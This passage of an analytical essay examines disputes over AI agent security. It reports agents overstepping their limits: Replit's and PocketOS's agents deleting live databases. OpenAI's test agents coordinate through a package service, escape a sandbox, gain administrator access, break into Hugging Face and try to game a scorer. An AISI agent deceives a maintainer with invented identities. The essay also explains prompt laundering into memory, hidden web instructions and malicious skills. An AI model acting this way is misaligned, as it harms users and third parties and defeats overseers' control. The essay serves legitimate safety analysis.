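OpenClaw's exclusion for memory files rests on the maintainers' assumption that anyone who can change these files is already trusted, but the agent writes to them too. The same weakness appeared in the MCP dispute. ClawBeat's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent blocked a hostile instruction but recorded parts of it in its memory, where they could influence the agent later. The attacker doesn't need write access to the files, so it isn't clear that the exclusion applies.

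### What the advisories leave out

Suwansathit and colleagues began with 190 advisories in February and had 470 by 15 April. That is about six a day over eleven weeks, for a project run largely by volunteers. Only 11 of the 470 (2.3%) concerned the text the model reads, while 121 concerned the gateway and 119 concerned the connections to chat apps.

The policy helps to keep the share low, because reports that the maintainers closed as out of scope would not have become advisories. A low share therefore doesn't mean that prompt injection was a minor danger. Estimating how often people reported prompt injection would require the closed reports as well.

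The figures are better evidence that OpenClaw had many conventional flaws, which the maintainers could fix in conventional ways. For example, if an owner allowed messages only from the Nextcloud user with the permanent ID "alice", OpenClaw also accepted messages from anyone with the display name "alice". Anyone on the same service could therefore change their display name and give the agent orders. Thirteen advisories record this kind of mistake across different chat services.

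In the Telegram version, the developers had written an automated test to confirm that OpenClaw accepted approved people by username. Telegram users can give up a username, and a stranger can then claim it. After the report, the developers reversed the test to check that OpenClaw refused usernames. They had considered the behaviour a feature until someone explained how to abuse it, which is a reason not to dismiss a reported vulnerability just because the software is "working as designed".

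An outside audit later in the year found fewer and milder problems. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two rated high and none critical, and that the maintainers fixed everything that needed action. One recurring problem was that permissions didn't carry over correctly when a request passed through several steps. A similar flaw had set off a public argument in the spring.

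### The argument over the pairing flaw

Before a new device can control an OpenClaw gateway, someone has to approve its pairing request. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) describes how a caller who was allowed to pair devices, but wasn't an administrator, could approve a device that asked for administrator rights. OpenClaw didn't pass the caller's permissions to the final check. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.28.

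Goodin (2026), in *OpenClaw gives users yet another reason to be freaked out about security*, presented the flaw as an example of why security practitioners had been warning about OpenClaw for more than a month. According to the article's subheading, attackers could "silently gain admin unauthenticated access", but VulnCheck lists the attack as requiring low-level privileges.

In an online discussion, OpenClaw's lead developer agreed that this was a privilege escalation bug but rejected the idea that any random Telegram or Discord message could exploit it, and considered the practical risk low. A critic cited a published claim in reply that 63% of the OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet ran without authentication. On those, a stranger could connect and receive the pairing rights the attack required.

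Both could be right about the installations they had in mind. If only the owner can reach a gateway, an attacker has to get in some other way before using the flaw. If a gateway is open to the internet and has no login, the word "unauthenticated" is accurate. The 63% is a share of exposed installations only, so it doesn't show how many users were in danger. But the critic was describing a real group of users, since Tenable reports that researchers at SlowMist and other firms had found many with misconfigured, exposed control pages.

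OpenClaw's maintainers exclude publicly exposed installations from their policy. The lead developer's view of the risk fits the installations the project supports, but some people ran installations that fit the critic's view. Someone could narrow the disagreement by estimating how many gateways were exposed without a login, and how many of those could reach anything valuable.

The severity scores did little to help because they varied. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33579* gives 8.1, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) lists a score of 8.6 from the day VulnCheck published the record. By 6 April, VulnCheck's record gave 9.4 under the newest version of CVSS and 9.9 under an older one.

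VulnCheck moved the flaw from "high" (8.6) to "critical" (9.4) by raising its estimate of the damage to include loss of service and harm to other systems. The higher estimate is reasonable for an agent whose purpose is to act on other systems, but VulnCheck rated the attack as equally difficult in both scores.

Evidence of real attacks was scarce. Shodan shows a score of almost zero on EPSS, a system that predicts whether attackers will exploit a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers couldn't readily automate the attack. But CISA made that entry less than fourteen hours after VulnCheck published the record, so the entry is weak evidence of what happened later.

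A strict reading of OpenClaw's policy might have allowed the maintainers to reject this report, since they treat everyone who has logged in to a gateway as trusted, but they accepted it. An outside company, VulnCheck, assigned the identifier, so the project's list of exclusions doesn't alone determine what enters the public catalogue.

### The case for a narrow scope

A clear list of exclusions can keep some weak reports from reaching volunteer maintainers, who receive large numbers of them. *Not a security issue* (2026) describes an automated review of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The tool applied curl's written policy and set aside findings that required the user to run curl with an attacker's settings. The review produced less noise than comparable reviews of projects without a written policy. The article also mentions that ISC found 89% of the reports from one platform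 to be false positives.

Another report that a model obeyed hidden text may also give the maintainers nothing new to fix. They can't retrain the model, and the user chooses which model to run. Irarrázaval thought that choice mattered in his email contest.

OpenClaw had not promised to stop such attacks either. In January, OpenClaw told users in *Security* (2026) that no setup was "perfectly secure" and that giving an agent this much control over their machine was "spicy". Rejecting a report about a danger that the documentation already describes is at least consistent.

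### Harm outside the scope

These arguments are about what the maintainers owe to people who send them reports. How the maintainers would classify a report doesn't change the harm to a user who loses a cloud key to a hidden instruction.

The harm can also come from ordinary use. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* gives the example of a user asking the agent to research a topic and write a social media post. A web page with hidden instructions could make the agent read secrets and publish them in the post. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has a reason to sound alarmed, but its example relies only on behaviour that OpenClaw's maintainers tell users to expect.

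Suwansathit and colleagues explain why a test based on boundaries tends to miss such cases. A hidden instruction changes the model's goal, and the model then makes a request that it has permission to make. The software that enforces the rules has no way to detect that an outsider's instruction led to the request.

They also describe a malicious skill, an add-on that gives the agent new instructions. The attacker presented it as a tool for looking up financial data, but its instructions told users to install the attacker's program first. OpenClaw loaded the skill as trusted text, and the agent could pass the request on to its user with the same authority as any other advice. Tenable mentions a few hundred malicious skills in ClawHub, the public collection people install them from. OpenClaw's maintainers advise people to install only plugins they trust, but this skill was designed to look trustworthy.

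A warning in the documentation also works less well if people choose the product because it has few limits. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026) that with OpenClaw "the only rule is that it has no rules". People attracted by that freedom seem unlikely to switch on a sandbox they have to find and configure themselves.

The maintainers can't make a model immune to hidden instructions, but they choose the default settings. If they turned the sandbox on by default, a hidden instruction inside it could reach the user's keys only by crossing a boundary the maintainers had agreed to defend. Their policy would then cover much more of the harm users fear. But the agent could do less when first installed, and some users would turn the sandbox off.

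## Damage with no attacker: deleted data and tests that reached real targets

An agent can destroy data or break into a company's systems even when no attacker has planted instructions for it. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a customer's trial. A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. With no attacker to blame, people argued over whether the fault lay with the agent or with the people who had built its environment and given it access.

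### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the online software business, was testing Replit's agent and posting about it publicly as he went. He was "vibe coding", which means describing an application in ordinary language and letting an agent write and run it. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

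According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file of standing instructions also told the agent to show every proposed change and wait for permission. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. In a Hacker News thread copied on the site frontpage, the commenter maxbond drew a more mundane explanation from Lemkin's posts. According to maxbond, some tests were failing, the agent reran a script that sets up the database's tables, and the script cleared them.

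The more mundane explanation is more useful, because a model accused of a mistake tends to produce a fluent confession whether or not it describes the cause. The agent's other answers were also unreliable. It told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database and that no backup existed, but he recovered the data himself. He might have lost it for good if he had accepted that answer, and he told Fortune that he would now challenge a statement like that.

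Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, according to NDTV (2025). He also said staff had worked over the weekend to start automatically separating development databases from live ones. Replit also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything.

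Many developers on Hacker News blamed Lemkin. One, codechicago277, wrote that the fault lay "entirely with the human operator" for connecting a model to a live database without understanding the risk. Another commenter, maxbond, pointed out that the agent had already ignored earlier freezes, so Lemkin had been warned. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* confirms that Lemkin was complaining about "rogue changes" and fabricated data before the deletion.

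Others asked why the product had allowed it. consumer451, who builds software with such agents, couldn't understand why the tools didn't enforce basic habits such as keeping an agent away from live data. croes linked to an interview in which Masad said Replit no longer cared about professional coders, and argued that nobody could therefore blame its customers for failing to act like professionals.

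This second argument seems better in Replit's case. The company advertised to people who don't know how databases work, so it could hardly expect them to keep a live database separate from a test one, and it was able to start doing this for them within days. An engineer who made the same mistake on a self-built system would have a weaker excuse.

Lemkin eventually gave the agent a copy of the database that he could lose without harm. The freeze had only been text in the model's input, and no software enforced it. Another customer posted *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone* on Replit's forum. The customer told other users to keep backups and didn't necessarily blame the company, since the agent had probably done what it was asked, but wondered whether Replit hadn't already introduced safeguards against this.

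### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Both the customer and the hosting company, Railway, published accounts of a data deletion in 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, wrote that the coding agent Cursor had deleted his live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway. Cursor was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent had been working in a staging environment, a test version of the system. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data after two days.

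Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* how one request could delete so much. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. Deletions made on Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, but deletions made through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately.

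Crane demanded stricter confirmations, among other changes. Some developers replied that a programming interface has nowhere to type a confirmation, and that customers should check what a token can do before leaving it where an agent might find it. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to those made through the programming interface. The delay doesn't depend on a typed confirmation, and it protects customers whether the mistake is made by an agent, a faulty script or an engineer. On the developers' second point, Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process hadn't made it obvious which kind of token to use.

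None of this explains why the agent used a token it had found to delete something it had never been told to touch. Most contractors asked to repair a test system would stop and ask first. Anthropic had recorded similar behavior by agents its own staff used, so the PocketOS case was probably not a one-off, though two examples don't show how common the behavior is.

### How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face

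In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents working in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet. The company had left out several protections that its customers get, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory, which had its own connection to the internet.

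The trouble began two months earlier during training. In its longer technical report, OpenAI describes a spreadsheet task on 8 May that depended on linked files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and replied, turning the service into an unplanned message board.

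OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence:

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | One internal team saw some of this in late May |
| 26 to 27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Security staff took it offline, closed some routes and resumed testing |
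| 8 to 13 July | Rebuilt the message board, returned to the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI was unaware of the break-in |
| 13 to 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert on 19 July led to an investigation |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. By then the agents had used passwords and keys exposed on the internet, along with previously unknown software flaws, to run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, another cloud company, and an account at a service that OpenAI didn't name. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

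Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI took a week to notice, and raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or hospital. The response to the June alert is at least as troubling, because responders had already traced the activity to the test and knew that agents were using the package service as a message board, but decided the test could continue.

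### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spend a total of six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and the already released GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

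Within four hours, the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym. They kept going because some of them had read the published paper about the test and inferred that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. According to their written reasoning, agents most often joined the attack to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

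Many of the tasks may have had no honest solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents seldom gave up, and they influenced one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, including one that wrote that what it saw was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

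Training seems to have encouraged this conduct. In a run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training then reinforced the habit. In another example OpenAI published from its investigation, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package exploited a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. In its reasoning, the agent asked whether this was allowed, then dismissed the question.

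OpenAI also estimated that the instructions and surrounding software ChatGPT customers get, which were missing from the test, could reduce the research model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The company says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, also missing, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This claim probably benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the test, which nobody did in June.

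### The UK institute's tests

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving one of their research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents attempted cybersecurity exercises on simulated networks. Seven models made 122 attempts. In ten of those attempts, between 25 and 28 July, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations.

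In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it and that people's vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, so none of them had to break out of a test environment to get online. The developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity, were switched off. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because others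 behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. If the two models were equally prone to such conduct and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for nine or more of the ten bad runs only about 2% of the time.

The runs weren't independent, though. Later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and AISI says most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined, but that is only about nine runs each if AISI divided them evenly. A model could complete nine runs without an unsanctioned action even if it took them in more than one in four runs on average.

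### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Some readers took the two incidents as early examples of people losing control of AI. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, puts incidents of this kind at Level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 4. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot" that might be the last one, giving her personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI also used the phrase "warning shot."

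This reading doesn't depend on the agents being malicious. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and some did so after noting in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. OpenAI repaired the package service, but agents regained internet access within about a day after testing resumed. Agents that treat barriers as part of the problem to solve will get past more of them as they become more capable, including some that stopped earlier models. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

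Other commentators concentrated on what the testers had done. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, wrote "It happened again" and described AISI as having "accidentally attacked other companies" with the models' safety filters off, which attributes the attacks to the institute. Philipp Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counted about 17,600 recovered agent actions over four and a half days and said they "do not make a rogue AI". He wanted to separate what the models did from what the system around them permitted.

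Ahmed (2026) argues in *‘Going rogue’*, a commentary for Fortune, that phrases like "going rogue" suit the companies, because the public will hold people less responsible for agents that seem to act on their own. He quotes Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, on a "shell game" in which designer, deployer and user can each point to someone else. The coverage of PocketOS gives this argument some support. Computing wrote in its headline that the agent had gone "rogue", but a token with narrower permissions or a delayed deletion would have protected the customer, however the agent's behaviour is described.

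Ahmed also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said agents in an Anthropic case were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That may be fair there, but it doesn't fit AISI's case, because the institute told an agent to solve an exercise and didn't tell it to invent people and deceive a maintainer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI regarded this as its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without a specific instruction. Ahmed's conclusion doesn't depend on Seth's remark, because people chose the task, the training and the internet connection, and they can answer for those choices even if they didn't foresee the result.

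Out-Law mentions commentators who suspected the developers of staging a publicity stunt, and Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* links to an earlier article headed "Real worry or marketing?" about Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had hacked three companies. But outside organisations have confirmed the events. Hugging Face reported its intrusion before OpenAI admitted any part in it, and GitHub, the code-sharing site where AISI's agents had been active, confirmed that the agents had broken its rules. OpenAI also had to admit that its staff had seen warnings and let the test continue, which is poor publicity. A company could still exaggerate the significance of a real event, and in its first disclosure OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion "unprecedented".

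Part of the dispute arises because "rogue" can mean two things. It can mean that an agent acted without authorisation, which the published evidence establishes for both incidents. It can also mean that the agent had its own aims, but there is little evidence for this. Most of the agents were pursuing a test score, although OpenAI found some that stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group. Ahmed objects to the implication that nobody is responsible, but neither meaning implies that.

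### What METR's catalogue counts

Two well-publicised incidents are weak evidence of how agents behave in general. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) is a wider collection, listing 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions.

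Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Within each tier, an AI grader ranks cases of overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and cases of deception by how hard they would have been to discover reliably.

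These scores don't measure damage. Deleting a company's only database with an unsecured key takes little skill, so it could rank below an ingenious trick that hurt nobody. The Replit case might not qualify, because the agent may have misunderstood what the script would do, in which case it didn't knowingly exceed its task. It's unclear from the published accounts whether the agent misunderstood.

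METR took 18 of the cases from its own evaluations. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the ones that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. Of those, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three were in an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously.

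Almost half the catalogue comes from one company's publications, and a developer that published nothing would barely appear in it. Ranking developers by their number of entries would therefore penalise the ones that disclose most. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents attempted and searching all of them equally thoroughly, and METR has neither the count nor such a search. AISI does have the total number of runs, but its ten in 122 come from an unusual test with the filters off. Anthropic's auto mode data on real work covers only flagged sessions.

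METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 cases, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is encouraging, but an agent that had defeated its monitor would be less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

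*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need details of the tools an agent used and of its written reasoning, which voluntary databases usually lack. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included such reasoning, but limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour, so they couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these terms and wanted outsiders to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates air crashes, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR is asking for permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

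### Testing the agent and its surroundings separately

With that access, investigators could test the two possible causes by changing one thing at a time.

The first comparison would test different models in the same environment. AISI's figures point to a real difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, subject to the doubts about independence. OpenAI's figures are less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity, but without knowing how many runs each model had, nobody can tell whether it was less likely to take part in a given run or had fewer runs.

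The other half of the experiment is to put the same model in different surroundings, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is the best evidence so far. It strongly supports people who blame the set-up, but it doesn't rule out the agent as a cause. A hundredth of the 700 agents that joined the attack would still be seven, and one agent was enough to restart the message board.

OpenAI could run two more useful experiments. The first would compare versions of the research model from before and after the training that rewarded cheating, in the same sandbox and on the same tasks. The second would replace the 198 unsolved tasks with hard ones that have a known solution, or give agents an accepted way to report that a task is impossible. If the break-ins stopped in the second experiment, the people who blame the tests would have a strong case. OpenAI has begun training its models to stop safely when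 a task is broken, so it apparently expects this to help.

The two explanations compete only if blame is a fixed quantity to be divided between them. Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in one run out of a hundred, and its surroundings let half of those attempts through, so that about five succeed in a thousand runs. Halving either rate would halve the damage, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the five was the agent's. Real cases have the same structure, because damage requires both an action and something that action can reach.

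The calculation also treats the two figures as unrelated, which is more accurate in some cases than in others. If Replit's agent can't reach the live database, it can't delete it, however badly it misunderstands an instruction. OpenAI's sandbox had to contain agents that were looking for ways out, and the company says it had tested the sandbox beforehand. With agents like those, a more capable model raises both figures, so a set-up that was adequate in the spring may be inadequate by the summer even if nobody has changed it.

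Responsibility is divided differently in each case. OpenAI made both the model and the sandbox, so blaming one rather than the other wouldn't clear the company. AISI chose the open connection but Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so questions about the connection are for the institute and questions about the model are for Anthropic. At PocketOS, the agent, the model, the hosting service and the customer's token came from four parties. Three of them could each have prevented the loss or made it easier to undo: Anthropic with a more cautious model, Railway with a delayed deletion, and Crane's company with a token that had narrower permissions.

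## Where the arguments miss each other, and where they truly conflict

The five disputes were about different products, but people kept using the same few arguments. They also often replied to a claim the other side hadn't quite made. For example, a researcher would show that an attack could work, and a developer would answer that it hadn't happened yet, although both statements can be true.

| Dispute | Worst case claimed | Evidence offered | Main reply | What was in dispute |
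|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | An unattended agent hands a developer's machine to an attacker | Rehberger's attack, which worked in 10 of 15 runs | Most people approve dangerous commands anyway | Whether to judge a default by the average user or by a determined attacker, and what the mode promises |
| The lethal trifecta | A prompt injection causes a headline disaster | A long list of working attacks, and the Challenger comparison | No such disaster has happened | How probable a possible attack is, and for whom |
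| Model Context Protocol | Strangers take over up to 200,000 servers | Break-ins on six live platforms, twelve CVEs, 150 million downloads | The software works as designed, and the products misuse it | Who should prevent a mistake that many developers make |
| Copilot and OpenClaw | Hidden text or a stranger's message takes control of an assistant | Demonstrations and severity scores | The attack crosses no boundary, or needs an unsupported set-up | What the makers promise to defend, and what users expect |
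| Damage with no attacker | Agents destroy a company's data or break into other companies | Real losses and break-ins | People gave the agents too much access | Whether to treat the event as an agent's attack or an operator's accident, and who should have prevented it |

The same person sometimes makes both the claim and the reply. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) described getting enormous value from agents with as few restrictions as possible while worrying deeply about the risks. He opened the talk with the case for always using --dangerously-skip-permissions.

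### How people make a worst case credible

A demonstration can persuade even someone who distrusts the person giving it. In July 2025 the security company Zenity Labs built a replica of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Zenity emailed hidden instructions to the replica and got it to reply with customer data. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many are overhyped, but calls this one "sobering reading". Like any proof of concept, the demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often anyone will try it. A replica may also lack protections that the original has.

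Severity scores help people decide which flaws to fix first, but they are poor evidence of how much harm to expect. People can also score the same flaw differently, as they did with OpenClaw's pairing flaw. A high score is more credible when it comes from the vendor, which has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product. TechRadar reports that Microsoft rated CoSnitch, a flaw in Copilot, 8.8 out of 10.

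An exposure count is convincing if the people or machines it counts could suffer the attack. OX Security's count of 7,374 servers comes closer to meeting that standard than its count of 150 million downloads.

A comparison with a past disaster should match it in cause as well as scale. *When "Expected Behavior" Means RCE* (2026) likens the MCP flaw to one disclosed in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. Attackers could take over a server by getting it to log a certain line of text. The comparison is reasonable on scale, because MCP's code is also inside a great many products. But programs log strangers' text all the time, so ordinary use of Log4j was enough to expose a server, whereas a product built on MCP is exposed in this way only if a stranger's text can reach its configuration.

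People also use the Challenger disaster to make different points. Rehberger used it as an example of standards that slip without anyone noticing. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025) draws the lesson that NASA reformed only after the disaster. AI companies could also reform only after a disaster, even if their standards aren't slipping.

### How people discount a worst case

"It hasn't happened yet" is a good argument if there have been many chances for the harm to occur and someone would have noticed it. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), a developer reports only two bad events in months of running agents without permission prompts on a personal machine and some unimportant servers. One was a deleted backup, which does little harm only if nobody needs it later. The report is useful evidence about accidents in that kind of work, but much weaker evidence about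 attacks, since there is no sign that anyone tried to attack the agents.

Calling a report out of scope doesn't protect the user, but it is a convincing reason to reject the report if the vendor published its rule beforehand and applies it consistently. Microsoft can point to reports it accepted, such as EchoLeak, a Copilot attack that used prompt injection. EchoLeak has its own CVE number, and Microsoft lists it as fixed.

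Blaming the user is reasonable if the user had a clear warning and a practical alternative. In the discussion thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory Wiped my whole Mac*, the commenter orliesaurus pointed out that the --dangerously-skip-permissions flag "does exactly what it says", and the name is certainly a warning. The argument is weaker when a product attracts people who can't be expected to understand the danger, as Replit's did, or when so many people make the same mistake that the design probably encourages it.

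Anyone who objects that a test is artificial should identify something in it that real attackers or users wouldn't have. The objection can apply to reassuring tests as well as alarming ones. In March, for example, auto mode's miss rate was about three times as high on real overeager actions as on synthetic data leaks. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so the gap doesn't prove that synthetic tests are easier, but it is a reason not to rely on synthetic tests alone.

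Fisher argues against approval prompts on the grounds that the alternative is worse, and Anthropic defended auto mode in the same way when it compared the classifier with people who approved nearly everything. This argument applies only to the alternatives compared, and neither comparison shows that auto mode on an ordinary laptop is as safe as a container with no credentials. Anthropic accepts that sandboxes are safe but calls them "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. That is fair, but developers with valuable credentials may still find the work worthwhile.

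The remaining argument, that the benefits outweigh the losses, is strongest when the same person enjoys the benefits, bears the losses and can recover from them. A developer can reasonably decide alone to risk a hobby project. But PocketOS's customers had no say in whether an agent could reach their bookings, and Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test.

### Possible harm and probable harm

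Even good arguments miss each other when people are answering different questions. In these disputes, one person might be talking about possible harms and another about probable ones, or one about attacks and the other about accidents. Some were thinking of the average user and others of a targeted victim. People also disagreed about whether to go by what a product promises or what its users believe about it, and about who should pay for prevention.

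Bruce Schneier, who said in 2025 that no agentic AI system was secure against prompt injection, had criticised worst-case thinking fifteen years earlier. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He has four objections:

- It considers only the costs of a decision and ignores the benefits.
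- It assumes that anyone proposing something must prove the nightmare impossible.
- It can support either side, since a nuclear plant could melt down but a country without one could run short of power.
- It treats ignorance as a reason to act, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with imagination.

Schneier's two positions are compatible, because an agent can be insecure against an attack that few people will ever suffer. He also thinks that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo. For agents, that puts the burden on the people who want to deploy them. But they have to show only that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is much easier than showing that no attack could succeed.

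In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a bad outcome arouses strong emotions, people concentrate on the outcome and think too little about its likelihood. In one experiment he describes, people would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Probability mattered far less when the threat was a painful electric shock. Sunstein and Zeckhauser report in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011) that people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a shock as a 100% chance. A vivid account of an agent wiping a company's database might have a similar effect on developers, though these experiments didn't test that.

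Sunstein also found the opposite error, in which people treat a small risk as zero. In one study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, that risk adds up to more than 1%. A developer who judges each approval separately can make the same mistake.

A risk can also be negligible for one person and serious for a company with millions of users. In Sunstein's example, an individual may sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but in a population of 200 million it would be expected to harm 400 people. A developer could therefore be right to ignore a flaw that Anthropic or Microsoft should take seriously.

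The sociologist Lee Clarke defends thinking about worst cases, which he says in *Worst Cases* (2005) "emphasizes consequences over probabilities". He is more cautious in his later article *Possibilistic thinking*, where he says that such thinking should not ignore likelihood. He argues that large disasters are too rare to give a meaningful distribution for calculating the odds. In University of Chicago Press' *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he gives the example of airline passengers, who know that crashes are very unlikely but also what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. He thinks it reasonable to worry about both.

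Clarke also points out that people buy life insurance although they probably won't die today. This example only partly supports him, because the price of insurance depends on the odds, and few people would buy it whatever the price. The example applies well to precautions that take little money or effort, such as a separate backup or a token with narrow permissions, which a developer can justify without a precise estimate of the risk. It is less helpful for deciding whether to give up agents altogether.

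Sunstein is closer to Clarke than his criticism of probability neglect suggests. He accepts that when people can't assign probabilities, they may do well to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. How far this applies to AI agents depends on the harm. Developers can count accidents in ordinary use, but nobody has a comparable record for an attack that criminals haven't yet tried.

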